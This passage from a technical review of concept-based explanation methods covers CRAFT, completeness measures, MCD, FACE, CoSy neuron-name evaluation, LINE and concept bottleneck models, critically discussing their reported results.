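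**Concept maps.** CRAFT locates a concept in a photograph by calculating how the amount of that concept would change with each pixel. The amount is the solution to an optimisation problem and has no explicit formula, so CRAFT uses the implicit function theorem to get the derivative from the conditions that hold at the solution. This produces a separate heatmap for each concept. In one example, a ResNet50 labelled an astronaut on the moon "shovel". CRAFT's heatmaps highlighted the ground as "dirt" and the spacesuit as "ski pants", which people often wear to shovel snow.

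Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT on the tasks where people predict a network's answers. In the husky and wolf task, which tests whether people can spot a classifier's bias, participants with CRAFT were right 90.6%, 97.3% and 95.5% of the time in three sessions. Participants without explanations were right 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% of the time. CRAFT's utility score was 1.53, against 1.34 for the best saliency method. It still scored 1.38 without the concept maps, so most of the benefit came from the concepts themselves.

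CRAFT did less well on the other tasks. It scored 1.15 on the leaves, barely above the 1.13 of two saliency methods. On the foxes it scored 0.87, which means people did worse with it than with no explanation. The large gain may therefore depend on the network having a shortcut that a few example crops can make obvious.

A separate study with 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people tested the recursion. Participants looked for the odd one out among five crops, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. The experts' accuracy rose from 70.2% with concepts to 74.8% with sub-concepts, which could be chance (p = 0.18), and the others' rose from 61.1% to 67.0% (p = 0.043). When asked whether a crop fitted better with the sub-concept or with its parent, both groups chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. One would expect this of any narrower group that contains the crop, so it's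 weak evidence that the sub-concepts are more meaningful.

### Do the concepts suffice?

A list of important concepts can still miss most of what a network uses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for this. They measure how closely each part of an input aligns with each concept direction and set weak alignments to zero. A small neural network then tries to rebuild the layer's activations from these numbers alone, and the original network makes its prediction from the result. The completeness score is

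η = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the original network − accuracy of guessing)

A score of 1 means that predictions made from the concepts are as accurate as the original predictions, and 0 means that they are no better than guessing.

Completeness is a property of a set of concepts, and it can't always be divided among them by looking at each one alone. Suppose a network answers "yes" when an odd number of ten independent, equally likely features are present. Knowing any nine of the features doesn't help predict the answer, so their completeness is 0, while all ten have a completeness of 1. Yeh and colleagues divide the credit using Shapley values from game theory. A concept's importance is the average amount by which it raises completeness when added to subsets of the other concepts.

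They also search for concepts that are complete. Training adjusts the directions to improve the predictions, and an extra term rewards directions that are close to some group of real patches and far from each other. In a synthetic test, images contained up to 15 kinds of shape, only five of which determined the labels. People who looked at the closest patches for each discovered concept identified all five shapes, compared with an average of 3.0 for ACE and 3.9 for principal components. Only eight people judged each method, but the gap is large.

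For a film-review classifier with 90% accuracy, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to about 89% accuracy. Two of the concepts consisted mostly of negative phrases and two mostly of positive ones. Adding phrases from the first negative concept to the end of reviews lowered the classifier's average score from 0.516 to 0.103.

A high score doesn't guarantee that people can understand the concepts. The network that rebuilds the activations has 500 hidden units and can combine concepts in complicated ways, so a large enough set of arbitrary directions might also score well. The extra term for interpretability is meant to prevent this, but Vielhaben and colleagues object to such terms in post-hoc methods because they may make a model look more interpretable than it is. Their warning about the objective seems right to me, though Yeh and colleagues' synthetic test is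 some evidence that their method found real structure.

### Subspaces in place of directions

Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD), by Vielhaben and colleagues, represents a concept as a subspace spanned by several directions, such as a plane, instead of assuming that it is a single direction. Police livery, for instance, might vary in colour and pattern in ways that one direction can't capture.

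To find the subspaces, MCD writes the activations at each image position as a combination of as few other activations as possible. Activations that help rebuild each other probably lie in the same subspace, so MCD clusters them and uses principal component analysis to find the main directions within each cluster. Any part of the activations outside the concept subspaces goes into a remainder.

The activations φ are then the sum of the concept parts and the remainder. If only averaging and a linear layer follow, a class score is φ · w plus a constant, where w holds the weights for that class. Each concept contributes the dot product of its part of φ with w, and these contributions plus the remainder's add up exactly to φ · w. This holds even if the concepts are poor, because the remainder contains whatever they miss.

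MCD's completeness score, η = 1 − |w⊥|²/|w|², measures the share of the squared weight that the concepts explain, where w⊥ is the part of the weights that lies outside all the concepts. Unlike Yeh and colleagues' score, it needs no extra training. But it ignores how often images activate the directions outside the concepts, so a large weight that rarely matters can lower the score. In their deletion test, Vielhaben and colleagues added concepts until η reached 0.5, which leaves half of the squared weight unexplained.

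That test also gave a reason to avoid perpendicular concepts. Accuracy stopped falling after the first concept was removed, both with principal components and with a version of MCD that forced its subspaces to be perpendicular. Both methods had put nearly everything relevant into one concept, which often covered the whole object.

### When a good reconstruction changes the prediction

Non-negative factorisation gives errors in all neurons equal weight, but errors in some neurons may affect the network's output more than others. A factorisation can therefore reconstruct the activations closely and still lose information the network uses. Suppose the class weights in the police van example are (1, 1, 50). An error of 0.1 in the first neuron changes the score by 0.1, while the same error in the third changes it by 5.

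*FACE* reports that this happens in practice. Given CRAFT's reconstructions, a ResNet-34 kept its answer for only 40% of the "train" images it had originally classified correctly. In the ImageNet averages, ICE had the lowest reconstruction error of the three methods (0.296, against 0.451 for CRAFT and 0.497 for FACE) but changed the predictions most.

FACE's remedy is to add a second term to the quantity it minimises:

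½‖A − UV‖² + λ · KL(p‖q)

The class probabilities from the original and the rebuilt activations are p and q, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q) is zero only when they are identical. The number λ sets how much weight the predictions get. Pinsker's inequality limits the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities to √(2KL). On ImageNet, FACE's average divergence for ResNet-34 was 0.220, which gives a loose limit of about 0.66 on a scale that runs to 2. CRAFT's divergence was only slightly worse, at 0.240. FACE's advantage was much larger on MobileNetV2, where its divergence was 0.221 and CRAFT's was 0.400.

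FACE's lead on the insertion and deletion scores also calls for some caution, because those scores measure predictions from rebuilt activations, which is close to what FACE trains for. Its concepts sometimes differ from CRAFT's. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT highlighted hair and FACE highlighted facial features. *FACE* includes no study of whether people understand the new concepts. Users also have to tune λ for each dataset. A value of 10⁻⁵ worked well on ImageNet, while values above about 1,000 made the explanations less faithful.

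### What the completeness guarantees cover

*FACE* claims that a small reconstruction error offers no control over predictions. Kůr and colleagues prove that it does offer some, provided that the rest of the network can't amplify differences without limit. Formally, there must be a constant L such that a change of size d in the activations never changes the output by more than L × d. Common network layers meet this condition. Then

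completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The fidelity error is the typical difference between the original outputs and those from the rebuilt activations. The completeness error is the smallest such difference that any function of the concept amounts could achieve. All three errors are root mean squares over a chosen set of inputs, so the error on a single image can be much larger.

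The two papers are compatible because L is large in *FACE*'s example. With the weights (1, 1, 50), L is about 50, so a reconstruction error of 0.1 could change the score by up to 5. In tests on a ResNet-50, the actual fidelity error was about a quarter of the limit just before the final layer and about a tenth of it one stage earlier. Most of the reconstruction error fell in directions that hardly affected the output.

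Kůr and colleagues also ask when the contributions of individual concepts add up to the prediction. If both the reconstruction and the rest of the network are weighted sums plus a constant, the contributions add up exactly to the score from the rebuilt activations. Adding the concept, removing it and multiplying its amount by the score's derivative then all give the same contribution. This holds for class scores computed from the last layer with any of the factorisations above, but generally not for earlier layers, where CRAFT looks for sub-concepts. For an autoencoder with a non-linear reconstruction, the upper limit on the error was hundreds of times larger than the error itself, too loose to be very useful.

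Concept contributions can add up exactly to a class score and still be divided in more than one way. The lettered door from the earlier example has activations (2, 3, 2) and class weights (1, 1, 0), which give a score of 5. The concepts "lettering" and "door" contribute 2 and 3. If the concepts are instead "plain door" and "lettered door", "lettered door" contributes all 5. Both explanations have zero reconstruction error and satisfy every guarantee, but only the first treats lettering as a separate concept. Kůr and colleagues accept that their results don't establish what a concept means, which requires a separate test.

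## CoSy: testing whether a concept name fits a neuron

Neither factorisation nor ACE's clustering names the concepts it finds. A person can name 25 concepts by hand, but one layer of a ResNet50 has 2,048 neurons, so researchers have built methods that name neurons automatically. In a convolutional network, "neuron" here means one channel of a layer, which produces a number for every position in the image. The same methods work for a direction in activation space or an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, since these also produce a number for each input.

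An automatically generated name for a neuron can be wrong without anyone noticing. *CoSy* (short for Concept Synthesis; Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking the name by generating pictures of what it describes and testing whether the neuron responds more to them than to ordinary photographs.

### How four methods choose a name

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, names neurons using images in which people have labelled every pixel. It marks the areas where a neuron is most active and compares them with the pixels labelled as each concept, such as "wheel". It measures the overlap by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one of them, with each count summed over all images. The neuron gets the name with the highest IoU, so the method can only assign names that are already among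 the pixel labels.

MILAN (2022) writes free descriptions. Its inventors collected people's descriptions of image regions and trained a captioning network on them. For the regions that activate a neuron most, MILAN looks for the description s with the highest value of

log p(s | regions) − λ log p(s)

The first term is high if a person would probably describe those regions as s. The second term lowers the score of descriptions that people use for almost anything, and λ controls the size of this penalty.

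CLIP-Dissect (2023) needs no labelled images. It uses CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, to measure how well a text matches an image. CLIP-Dissect picks the word that best matches the images on which the neuron is most active, choosing from a list such as the 20,000 most common English words. Like MILAN, it penalises words that match everything.

INVERT (2023) needs labels for whole images but not for pixels. It can join labels with AND, OR and NOT, and it picks the combination with the highest AUC. This AUC is the probability that a random image matching the combination activates the neuron more strongly than a random image that doesn't match.

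The methods maximise different quantities and were also tested in different ways. The INVERT and CLIP-Dissect papers checked names for output neurons, where the right answer is the class the neuron stands for. The MILAN paper compared the method's descriptions with ones written by people. Kopf and colleagues object that people in such studies usually describe only the images that activate a neuron most, which may not represent how it behaves on other images.

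### The test

CoSy accepts a name from any source and has three steps.

1. Put the name into a prompt, such as "realistic photo of a close up of [concept]", and generate images with a text-to-image model. Kopf and colleagues made 50 per name with Stable Diffusion XL.
2. Run these images and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network and record the neuron's activation on each. If the neuron gives a number for every position, take the average. The control photographs usually come from the validation set of the data used for training, so a few of them may show the concept too.
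3. Compare the two sets of activations.

Kopf and colleagues compare them in two ways. Call the control activations A₀ and the synthetic ones A₁. Then

AUC = (number of pairs with a < b) / (|A₀| × |A₁|), where a comes from A₀ and b from A₁

MAD = (mean of A₁ − mean of A₀) / (standard deviation of A₀)

MAD stands for mean activation difference. Suppose the control activations are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and the synthetic ones are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The synthetic activation is higher in eight of the nine pairs (all but 0.5 and 0.6), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The means are 0.3 and 0.7, and the standard deviation of the control activations is about 0.26, so the MAD is 0.4/0.26, or about 1.5.

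An AUC of 1 means that every synthetic image activated the neuron more strongly than every control image, and we'd expect 0.5 from a random name. AUC depends only on the order of the activations. If we change the 0.9 in the example to 9, the AUC stays at 0.89 but the MAD rises to 11.7.

### Checks on neurons whose names are known

The test would fail if networks reacted oddly to generated images. Kopf and colleagues therefore compared how four networks responded to generated images and real photographs of the same 50 ImageNet classes. The generated images activated the matching output neurons slightly more, but the difference was small compared with the variation between classes.

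The CoSy paper then gave 50 output neurons either their true class name or a random one. On ResNet18, true names had an average AUC of 0.98 and random names 0.47. On the other three networks, true names averaged 0.99 and random names between 0.44 and 0.49. The average MAD of true names was 6.5 on ResNet18 and 13.1 on ViT-B/16, a transformer, so MAD values are hard to compare across networks. The image generator's random seed hardly mattered. Across ten seeds and six classes, the AUC averaged 0.998.

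This shows that CoSy can detect a completely wrong name, which is fairly easy. A random ImageNet class is usually unrelated to the true one, whereas a naming method is more likely to be slightly wrong, for example by calling a neuron that responds to all dogs "poodle". Output neurons are also the easiest case, because their concepts are mostly objects with ordinary names that an image generator can draw.

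### The 2024 ranking

Kopf and colleagues next compared MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT on six networks, using 50 random neurons from a late layer of each. Two of the networks were trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. Each cell gives the average AUC, with the MAD in brackets.

| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.61 (0.69) | 0.93 (3.85) | 0.93 (3.23) |
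| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.44 (−0.08) | 0.95 (4.98) | 0.96 (4.62) |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 (0.12) | 0.78 (1.29) | 0.89 (1.67) |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 (0.37) | 0.95 (4.59) | 0.73 (2.70) |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | 0.56 (0.44) | 0.82 (2.52) | 0.85 (2.21) |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.65 (1.11) | 0.92 (3.73) | 0.94 (3.54) |

INVERT had the highest AUC on four networks and CLIP-Dissect on one, but CLIP-Dissect had the higher MAD on five of the six. On the four convolutional networks, their AUCs differ by at most 0.03, which could easily be due to the choice of 50 neurons. The gaps on the two transformers are too large for that, but one favors INVERT and the other favors CLIP-Dissect. INVERT also has a built-in advantage, as Kopf and colleagues acknowledge, because it chooses names by the same AUC formula that CoSy uses to grade them, although INVERT applies it to real images. I'd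 therefore call INVERT and CLIP-Dissect tied, with MILAN far behind.

The benchmark also restricted INVERT to one label per neuron, so it doesn't test the logical combinations that set INVERT apart from the others.

Scores were generally lower in earlier layers. Kopf and colleagues tested 50 neurons at each of several depths in ResNet18, adding a fourth method, FALCON, which matches captions to crops of highly activating images. INVERT and CLIP-Dissect still did reasonably well in the early layers, while MILAN and FALCON scored close to chance. Early neurons tend to detect simple features such as colours and textures, but the methods mostly gave them names of objects. Simple patterns are also hard to put into words. Scores may also be lower because a neuron for a common pattern such as an edge will respond to nearly every control photograph, so even the right name couldn't separate the two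 sets of images very well.

### LINE and the scores in 2026

The highest CoSy scores now belong to LINE, a method by Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*. It searches for a name by trial and error:

- LINE starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones.
- A language model looks at the names and their scores and proposes a new name.
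- Stable Diffusion XL draws five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the name's score.
- After ten rounds, the language model proposes a summary of the three best names, and LINE returns whichever name has scored highest.

For one neuron, the best starting names were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). The language model then suggested "flat surface", which scored only 0.11, and later "weightlifting", which had the highest score at 1.46.

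Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect, which captions crops of highly activating images and has a language model summarise the captions. These are the average AUCs over 100 neurons per network:

| Network | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| ResNet18, Places365 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
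| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| DINOv3 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

A bug in the published code lowered Describe-and-Dissect's scores on the last two networks. LINE also had the highest MAD on all six, although its lead over CLIP-Dissect on the Places365 ResNet18 could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

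The older methods scored lower here than in 2024. On the ImageNet ResNet50, CLIP-Dissect fell from 0.95 to 0.87 and INVERT from 0.96 to 0.88. Zaigrajew and colleagues had removed the dataset labels that Kopf and colleagues added to the two methods' vocabularies. This seems harsh on CLIP-Dissect, because LINE also starts from ImageNet's class names. If the 2024 scores are used instead, LINE's lead on this network shrinks from 0.10 to 0.02 over CLIP-Dissect and from 0.09 to 0.01 over INVERT, though the two studies used different samples of neurons.

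LINE also searches for names in almost the same way that CoSy tests them, and both use the same image generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues switched LINE to a different generator, FLUX, its average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93, still well above CLIP-Dissect's 0.84, so the shared generator explains little of LINE's lead. But LINE with FLUX still picks names by how strongly the neuron responds to generated pictures. Taking the best of the ten starting names by this measure, without any new proposals, gave an average AUC of 0.90. More than half of the lead therefore doesn't depend on the language model, and some of it may come from choosing names by nearly the same standard as the test.

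### Names that are too narrow or too broad

CoSy has a more basic problem with names that cover only part of what a neuron detects. If a neuron responds equally to dogs and cats, pictures generated from "dog", "cat" and "dog or cat" would all activate it equally. Since CoSy compares each set with the same control photographs, all three names would get the same score, though only "dog or cat" is right.

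Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 evaluation measures for this kind of flaw. They took neurons with a known or well-fitting concept, deleted the concept's label from a random half of the images that had it, and checked whether the neuron's score fell, as it should when the labels describe the neuron less well. A measure passed if the score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. The AUC that CoSy uses fell for only 53% of neurons and MAD for 60%. In the opposite test, which added the label to random images until the concept was about twice as common, both fell for more than 99% of neurons.

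Rare concepts cause most of these failures. If one photograph in a thousand shows a dog, moving half of the dog photographs into the comparison group barely changes an AUC. Five measures passed both tests, including IoU, which Network Dissection used in 2017.

The problem also appears with real neurons. For one neuron in the ImageNet ResNet50, CLIP-Dissect assigned the name "python" and INVERT assigned "turtle", each with an AUC of 0.99. LINE's two best names for it, "terrapin" and "boa constrictor", had almost equal activations. A user who saw only one of these names would think the neuron detects only snakes or only turtles, and couldn't tell from the score that the name was incomplete.

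The second test only required the score to fall slightly, so it doesn't show that CoSy reliably detects names that are too broad. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for huskies, 1 for other dogs and 0 for everything else, and a tenth of the control photographs show dogs. If the generator produces 50 images of dogs for the name "dog" and none shows a husky, the name still gets an AUC of 0.9. The MAD would be more useful, since "husky" would score over five times as high as "dog".

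A broad concept name may also produce images with too little variety. Kopf and colleagues generated images for "ladybug" and "pug", then for increasingly broad terms, up to "entity". The images for broad terms were no more varied than those for narrow ones. They started from only two terms, but the result is a reason to doubt that 50 images of "animal" would cover the range of animals.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining generated images with a second measure that uses existing photographs. Zaigrajew and colleagues did something similar. They used SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP, to estimate how well each name matched every photograph in a validation set, and correlated these estimates with the neuron's activations. Correlation is one of the measures that passed both tests.

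LINE had the highest average correlation, at 0.047, followed by Describe-and-Dissect at 0.041 and the other two at 0.024. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that LINE's names fit the full range of a neuron's activations. That conclusion seems much too strong, since a correlation of 0.047 accounts for about 0.2% of the variation. High correlations may be hard to reach for rare concepts, and SigLIP's estimates are noisy. Even so, a method with an average AUC of 0.95 explains very little of what these neurons do across ordinary photographs.

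### Names that the generator cannot draw

A low score doesn't prove that a name is wrong. MILAN's descriptions included "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing", and Kopf and colleagues think the difficulty of generating images of these contributed significantly to its low scores. They argue that an explanation should be easy for people to understand anyway. That is a fair objection to "nothing", but "white areas" is easy to understand and could be the correct name for a neuron in an early layer.

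The test can therefore favour objects over properties. For one neuron in the Places365 ResNet18, LINE's best names were "cab" and "rapeseed", INVERT's was "bus" and CLIP-Dissect's was "yellow". Together, these names suggest that the neuron responds to yellow things. CoSy gave "bus" an AUC of 0.86, "yellow" 0.84 and "cab" 0.57, perhaps because the generator drew yellow school buses but cabs of other colours.

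Specialised subjects are also difficult, because the generator may have had few training images of them. Zaigrajew and colleagues mention medical and satellite images as likely problems for LINE, and they would be likely problems for CoSy too. A generated bone spur that looks convincing to a layperson might not activate a neuron that detects real ones. Some labelling methods avoid generated images for such subjects. For example, *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) includes a case study on skin lesions that uses a version of CLIP adapted to that field.

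### Neurons with several meanings

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes as a network using combinations of neurons to represent many more concepts than it has neurons. If this is right, many neurons have no single correct name.

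For example, LINE named another neuron in the ImageNet ResNet50 "geyser", with an AUC of 0.99 and an average activation of 3.77. Pictures of an "oxygen mask" also activated the neuron, with an average of 2.90, which is more than it reaches on 99% of ImageNet photographs. LINE returns only the name "geyser", though a user can find the second meaning in its record of every name it tried. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that the search can also miss meanings altogether because it focuses on the best-scoring idea. In the weightlifting example, once that name had scored well, the language model spent the remaining rounds on bars, weights and similar equipment.

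*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a few methods that give longer descriptions. Compositional Explanations extends Network Dissection with formulas such as "cat OR dog", and a later version also covers images that activate the neuron less strongly. Linear Explanations adds weights, as in "3 × dog + 2 × cat", so a description can show that the neuron responds more to dogs than to cats.

Zaigrajew and colleagues tried joining LINE's three best names with "and". The average AUC hardly changed, from 0.95 to 0.96, but the average correlation rose by half, from 0.047 to 0.072. We'd expect this if single names leave out part of what neurons detect and CoSy can't measure the omission. The researchers didn't make this their main method because the longer names can be complicated or consist of synonyms.

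Single descriptions also fit neurons in language models poorly. Feldhus and Kopf cite a study by Bills and colleagues that used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. A language model then predicted each neuron's activations from its description. Only about 1,000 neurons (0.3%) scored 0.8 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. More recent work by Kopf and others gives such neurons several descriptions each. Other researchers instead use sparse autoencoders to look for units with a single meaning.

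### Causal tests of a name

CoSy compares different pictures, and a picture of a volcano differs from a control photograph in many ways besides the volcano. For a more controlled comparison, Zaigrajew and colleagues took photographs that strongly activated a neuron, used an image-editing model to remove the object the neuron was named after, and measured the activation again. Removing a volcano reduced one neuron's activation to nearly zero, and removing a steam train did the same for another neuron.

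The editing model sometimes left the object in place or changed something unrelated, so a person had to inspect the results. It also sometimes resized the image, which could lower the activation by itself. The paper reports individual examples but no overall success rate, so this evidence is weaker than the benchmark scores, though the approach seems promising.

Even a perfect edit would only show that the volcano activates the neuron. Faithfulness depends on whether the neuron also affects the network's answer. To test this, researchers have to change the neuron's activation directly and check whether the output changes as expected from the name. Feldhus and Kopf list three studies that did this in language models and see a growing demand for such tests. The CoSy benchmark doesn't include one, so a name could score well even if the neuron has no influence on the network's predictions.

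## Concept bottleneck models: predicting labels only through named concepts

The naming methods that CoSy tests identify what a network's neurons mean after training, whereas the designers of a concept bottleneck model choose the concept names before training. By 2020 a few groups had revived the attribute-based approach in deep networks for particular tasks, such as diagnosing retinal disease. Koh and colleagues studied it more systematically, asking how much the bottleneck reduces accuracy and whether people could improve the model's predictions by correcting the concepts.

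*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls their paper the seminal work on learning from concept labels. Interest has since grown quickly. Of the bottleneck papers Knab and colleagues surveyed, 2 appeared in 2020 and 50 in 2025.

### Correcting one concept

An invented model f(g(x)) classifies photographs of three bird species using three concepts. For each photograph x, the concept encoder g outputs a number between 0 and 1 for "black wings" (b), "white belly" (w) and "long tail" (t). Of these concepts, crows have only black wings, gulls have only a white belly, and magpies have all three. The label predictor f computes a score for each species from the three numbers and picks the species with the highest score.

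Suppose sunlight glints off a crow's belly, and the encoder outputs b = 0.9, w = 0.8 and t = 0.4.

| Species | Score | With the predicted concepts | With w corrected to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 2b − 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Magpie | 2b + 2w + 2t − 3 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Gull | 2w − 1 | 0.6 | −1.0 |

The model predicts "magpie". A birdwatcher who sees that the belly is black sets w to 0, and the prediction changes to "crow". This correction is called an intervention, and it requires no retraining. It also shows that the mistake was in w. If w had been correct and the model had still predicted "magpie", the fault would have been in the label predictor or another concept. Knab and colleagues count this kind of debugging among the main advantages of bottleneck models.

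An intervention changes a number inside the model, so its success isn't evidence about causes in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of a knee swollen by arthritis. Correcting the model's value for swelling could improve its estimate of the arthritis, even though making a healthy knee swell wouldn't cause arthritis.

The correction works cleanly because f receives no other information about the photograph. If the list of concepts is incomplete, designers can add a side channel, a path from the image to the label that bypasses the concepts. Koh and colleagues suggest this for future work but point out a drawback. The side channel might carry its own estimate of the belly's colour, and setting w to 0 would not change that estimate.

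### Three ways to train the two halves

Koh and colleagues turn an ordinary network into a bottleneck model by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept and training each neuron to match its concept's labels. Every training example must therefore include an image x, concept labels c and a final label y. After training, the model needs only the image.

Let L_Y measure the error in the final label and L_C the error in one concept. Koh and colleagues compare three training schemes, with each sum running over the training examples:

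- The independent model trains its halves separately. The encoder g minimises Σ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ), where j runs over the concepts, and the label predictor f minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y) using the true concept labels.
- The sequential model trains g in the same way, then trains f on the encoder's outputs by minimising Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) with g held fixed.
- The joint model trains both halves together by minimising Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)].

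The number λ sets the weight of the concept loss relative to the label loss. Suppose one encoder leads to an average label loss of 0.5 and a total concept loss of 2, while another leads to 0.4 and 5. With λ = 1, the joint losses are 2.5 and 5.4, so training favours the first. With λ = 0.01, they are 0.52 and 0.45, so training favours the second, although its concept predictions are much less accurate. As λ approaches zero, the joint model becomes a standard network trained without the concept labels. Koh and colleagues describe the sequential model as the case where λ goes to infinity.

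The independent label predictor learns from correct concept values but receives the encoder's imperfect predictions when the model is used. The sequential predictor can adapt to the encoder's typical mistakes. Joint training also lets the encoder adjust the concept values to help predict the label, which can give a value a meaning other than its name, a form of leakage.

### Knee x-rays and bird photographs

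The medical task uses 36,369 data points from 4,172 patients, where each data point is one knee at one visit. The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which radiologists use to rate the severity of knee osteoarthritis. The ten concepts, labelled individually for each image, describe narrowing of the joint space, bone spurs and hardening of the bone in different parts of the knee.

This task suits a bottleneck model because radiologists use these concepts to assign the grade. Koh and colleagues started with 18 concepts but dropped 8 that were absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays, because including such rare concepts had made the predicted grades worse.

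The concept labels are also incomplete, because radiologists recorded most of the concepts only for patients who had a grade of at least 2 in some knee at some visit. Following an earlier study, Koh and colleagues set the missing values to zero. The concepts then could not distinguish most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so Koh and colleagues merged the two grades, leaving a scale from 0 to 3. Patients with missing labels received zeros because their grades were low, so the concepts may predict the grade somewhat better here than they would if radiologists had recorded them for every knee.

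The bird task uses CUB, whose concept labels are noisy. Each label came from a single online worker with no expertise in birds, and workers disagreed about whether a belly was red or rufous (reddish-brown). Koh and colleagues therefore replaced the labels with the majority vote for each species, and kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species had after the vote. As they acknowledge, the new labels can still be wrong for a particular image, because a body part may be hidden or because males, females and young birds of one species can look different.

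If no two species share the same row of 112 values, the correct concepts identify the species with certainty, and a linear label predictor is enough, as in the three-bird example. Any errors on CUB would then have to come from the encoder's predictions or from a label predictor that handles them badly, not from the list of concepts. There is no such guarantee for the x-ray task, because two knees with the same grade can have different concepts.

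### How much accuracy the bottleneck cost

For the x-rays, Koh and colleagues used a ResNet-18 as the encoder and a small three-layer network as the label predictor. For the birds, they used Inception-V3 and a single linear layer. They chose the λ that gave the lowest label error while keeping the concepts accurate, which was 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds. Because the bird model's loss sums over 112 concepts, a λ of 0.01 gives the average concept loss about the same weight as the label loss.

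The x-ray errors below are root mean square errors in the grade, and the CUB errors are the share of photographs classified as the wrong species.

| Model | X-ray error | CUB error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.240 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.243 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.199 |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.175 |
| Standard, without the narrow layer | 0.443 | 0.173 |
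| Multitask | 0.425 | 0.162 |

On the x-rays, the joint and sequential models did better than the standard model, by more than the results varied between training runs. The independent model's error varied too much for a clear comparison. On CUB, every bottleneck model did worse than the standard model. The joint model made 14% more errors, and the sequential model made 39% more.

Koh and colleagues conclude that they "do not observe a tradeoff between high task accuracy and high concept accuracy". This is roughly right among the bottleneck models on CUB, since the joint model had both the lowest label error and the lowest concept error. But anyone deciding whether to use a bottleneck at all would compare the joint model's label error of 0.199 with the standard model's 0.175, and that gap is larger than the variation between runs. Koh and colleagues acknowledge "some trade-off" on CUB in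 a plot caption. Standard models and joint models with a small enough λ had the lowest label errors.

Comparison with a multitask model gives a better estimate of how much the bottleneck increases error. The multitask model learns from the same concept labels, which train its last layer to carry information about the concepts, but it doesn't have to predict the label from those concepts. On CUB, using the concept labels this way reduced the error from 0.175 to 0.162. The joint bottleneck's error was 3.7 percentage points higher than the multitask model's on CUB, but no higher on the x-rays. Koh and colleagues did not pursue multitask models because correcting a concept in one has no effect on the predicted label.

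*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also describes a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as common in these models, and attributes it to concepts that aren't expressive enough. That explanation doesn't fit CUB very well if each species has a unique set of concept values. The network seems to lose accuracy on CUB because it has to identify the species from 112 predicted concepts, some of which describe parts of the bird that the photograph doesn't show.

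Concept labels can also reduce the number of images needed. On the x-rays, the sequential model did about as well with a quarter of the data as the standard model did with all of it. Koh and colleagues point out that a doctor already examining an x-ray could add concept labels with little extra work, whereas obtaining more x-rays may involve invasive or expensive procedures. The benefit was much smaller on CUB, where the joint model was slightly more accurate than the standard one only when training data were scarce.

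### Concept accuracy compared with a standard network

Koh and colleagues tested whether a standard network learns the same concepts without concept labels. They trained linear models, called linear probes, to predict each concept from one layer's activations, much as TCAV does.

On CUB, the probes got 9.3% of the concept values wrong, compared with 3.1% to 3.4% for the bottleneck models, or about ten mistakes per photograph instead of about four. Koh and colleagues put the ratio of absent to present attributes at about nine to one, so a probe that always predicted "absent" would have an error of around 10%. They also report F1 scores, which would be zero for such a probe, of 0.77 for the probes and 0.92 for the bottleneck models, so the probes did recover a good deal of the concept information.

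The x-ray concepts have different scales, so Koh and colleagues standardised them. Always guessing the average would then give a root mean square error of about 1. The probes had an error of 0.68 and the bottleneck models about 0.53. They also probed a self-explaining neural network, a model whose training encourages interpretable features without specifying any concepts, and found the same error of 0.68 as for the other probes.

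These results support training on the concepts if one knows them in advance. They're weaker evidence that the standard networks lacked the information, because a linear probe may miss a concept that the activations represent nonlinearly. On the x-rays, Koh and colleagues probed several layers and reported the best result, but on CUB they probed only the layer just before the output. That layer presumably has only 112 neurons, so a probe on an earlier, wider layer might have done better.

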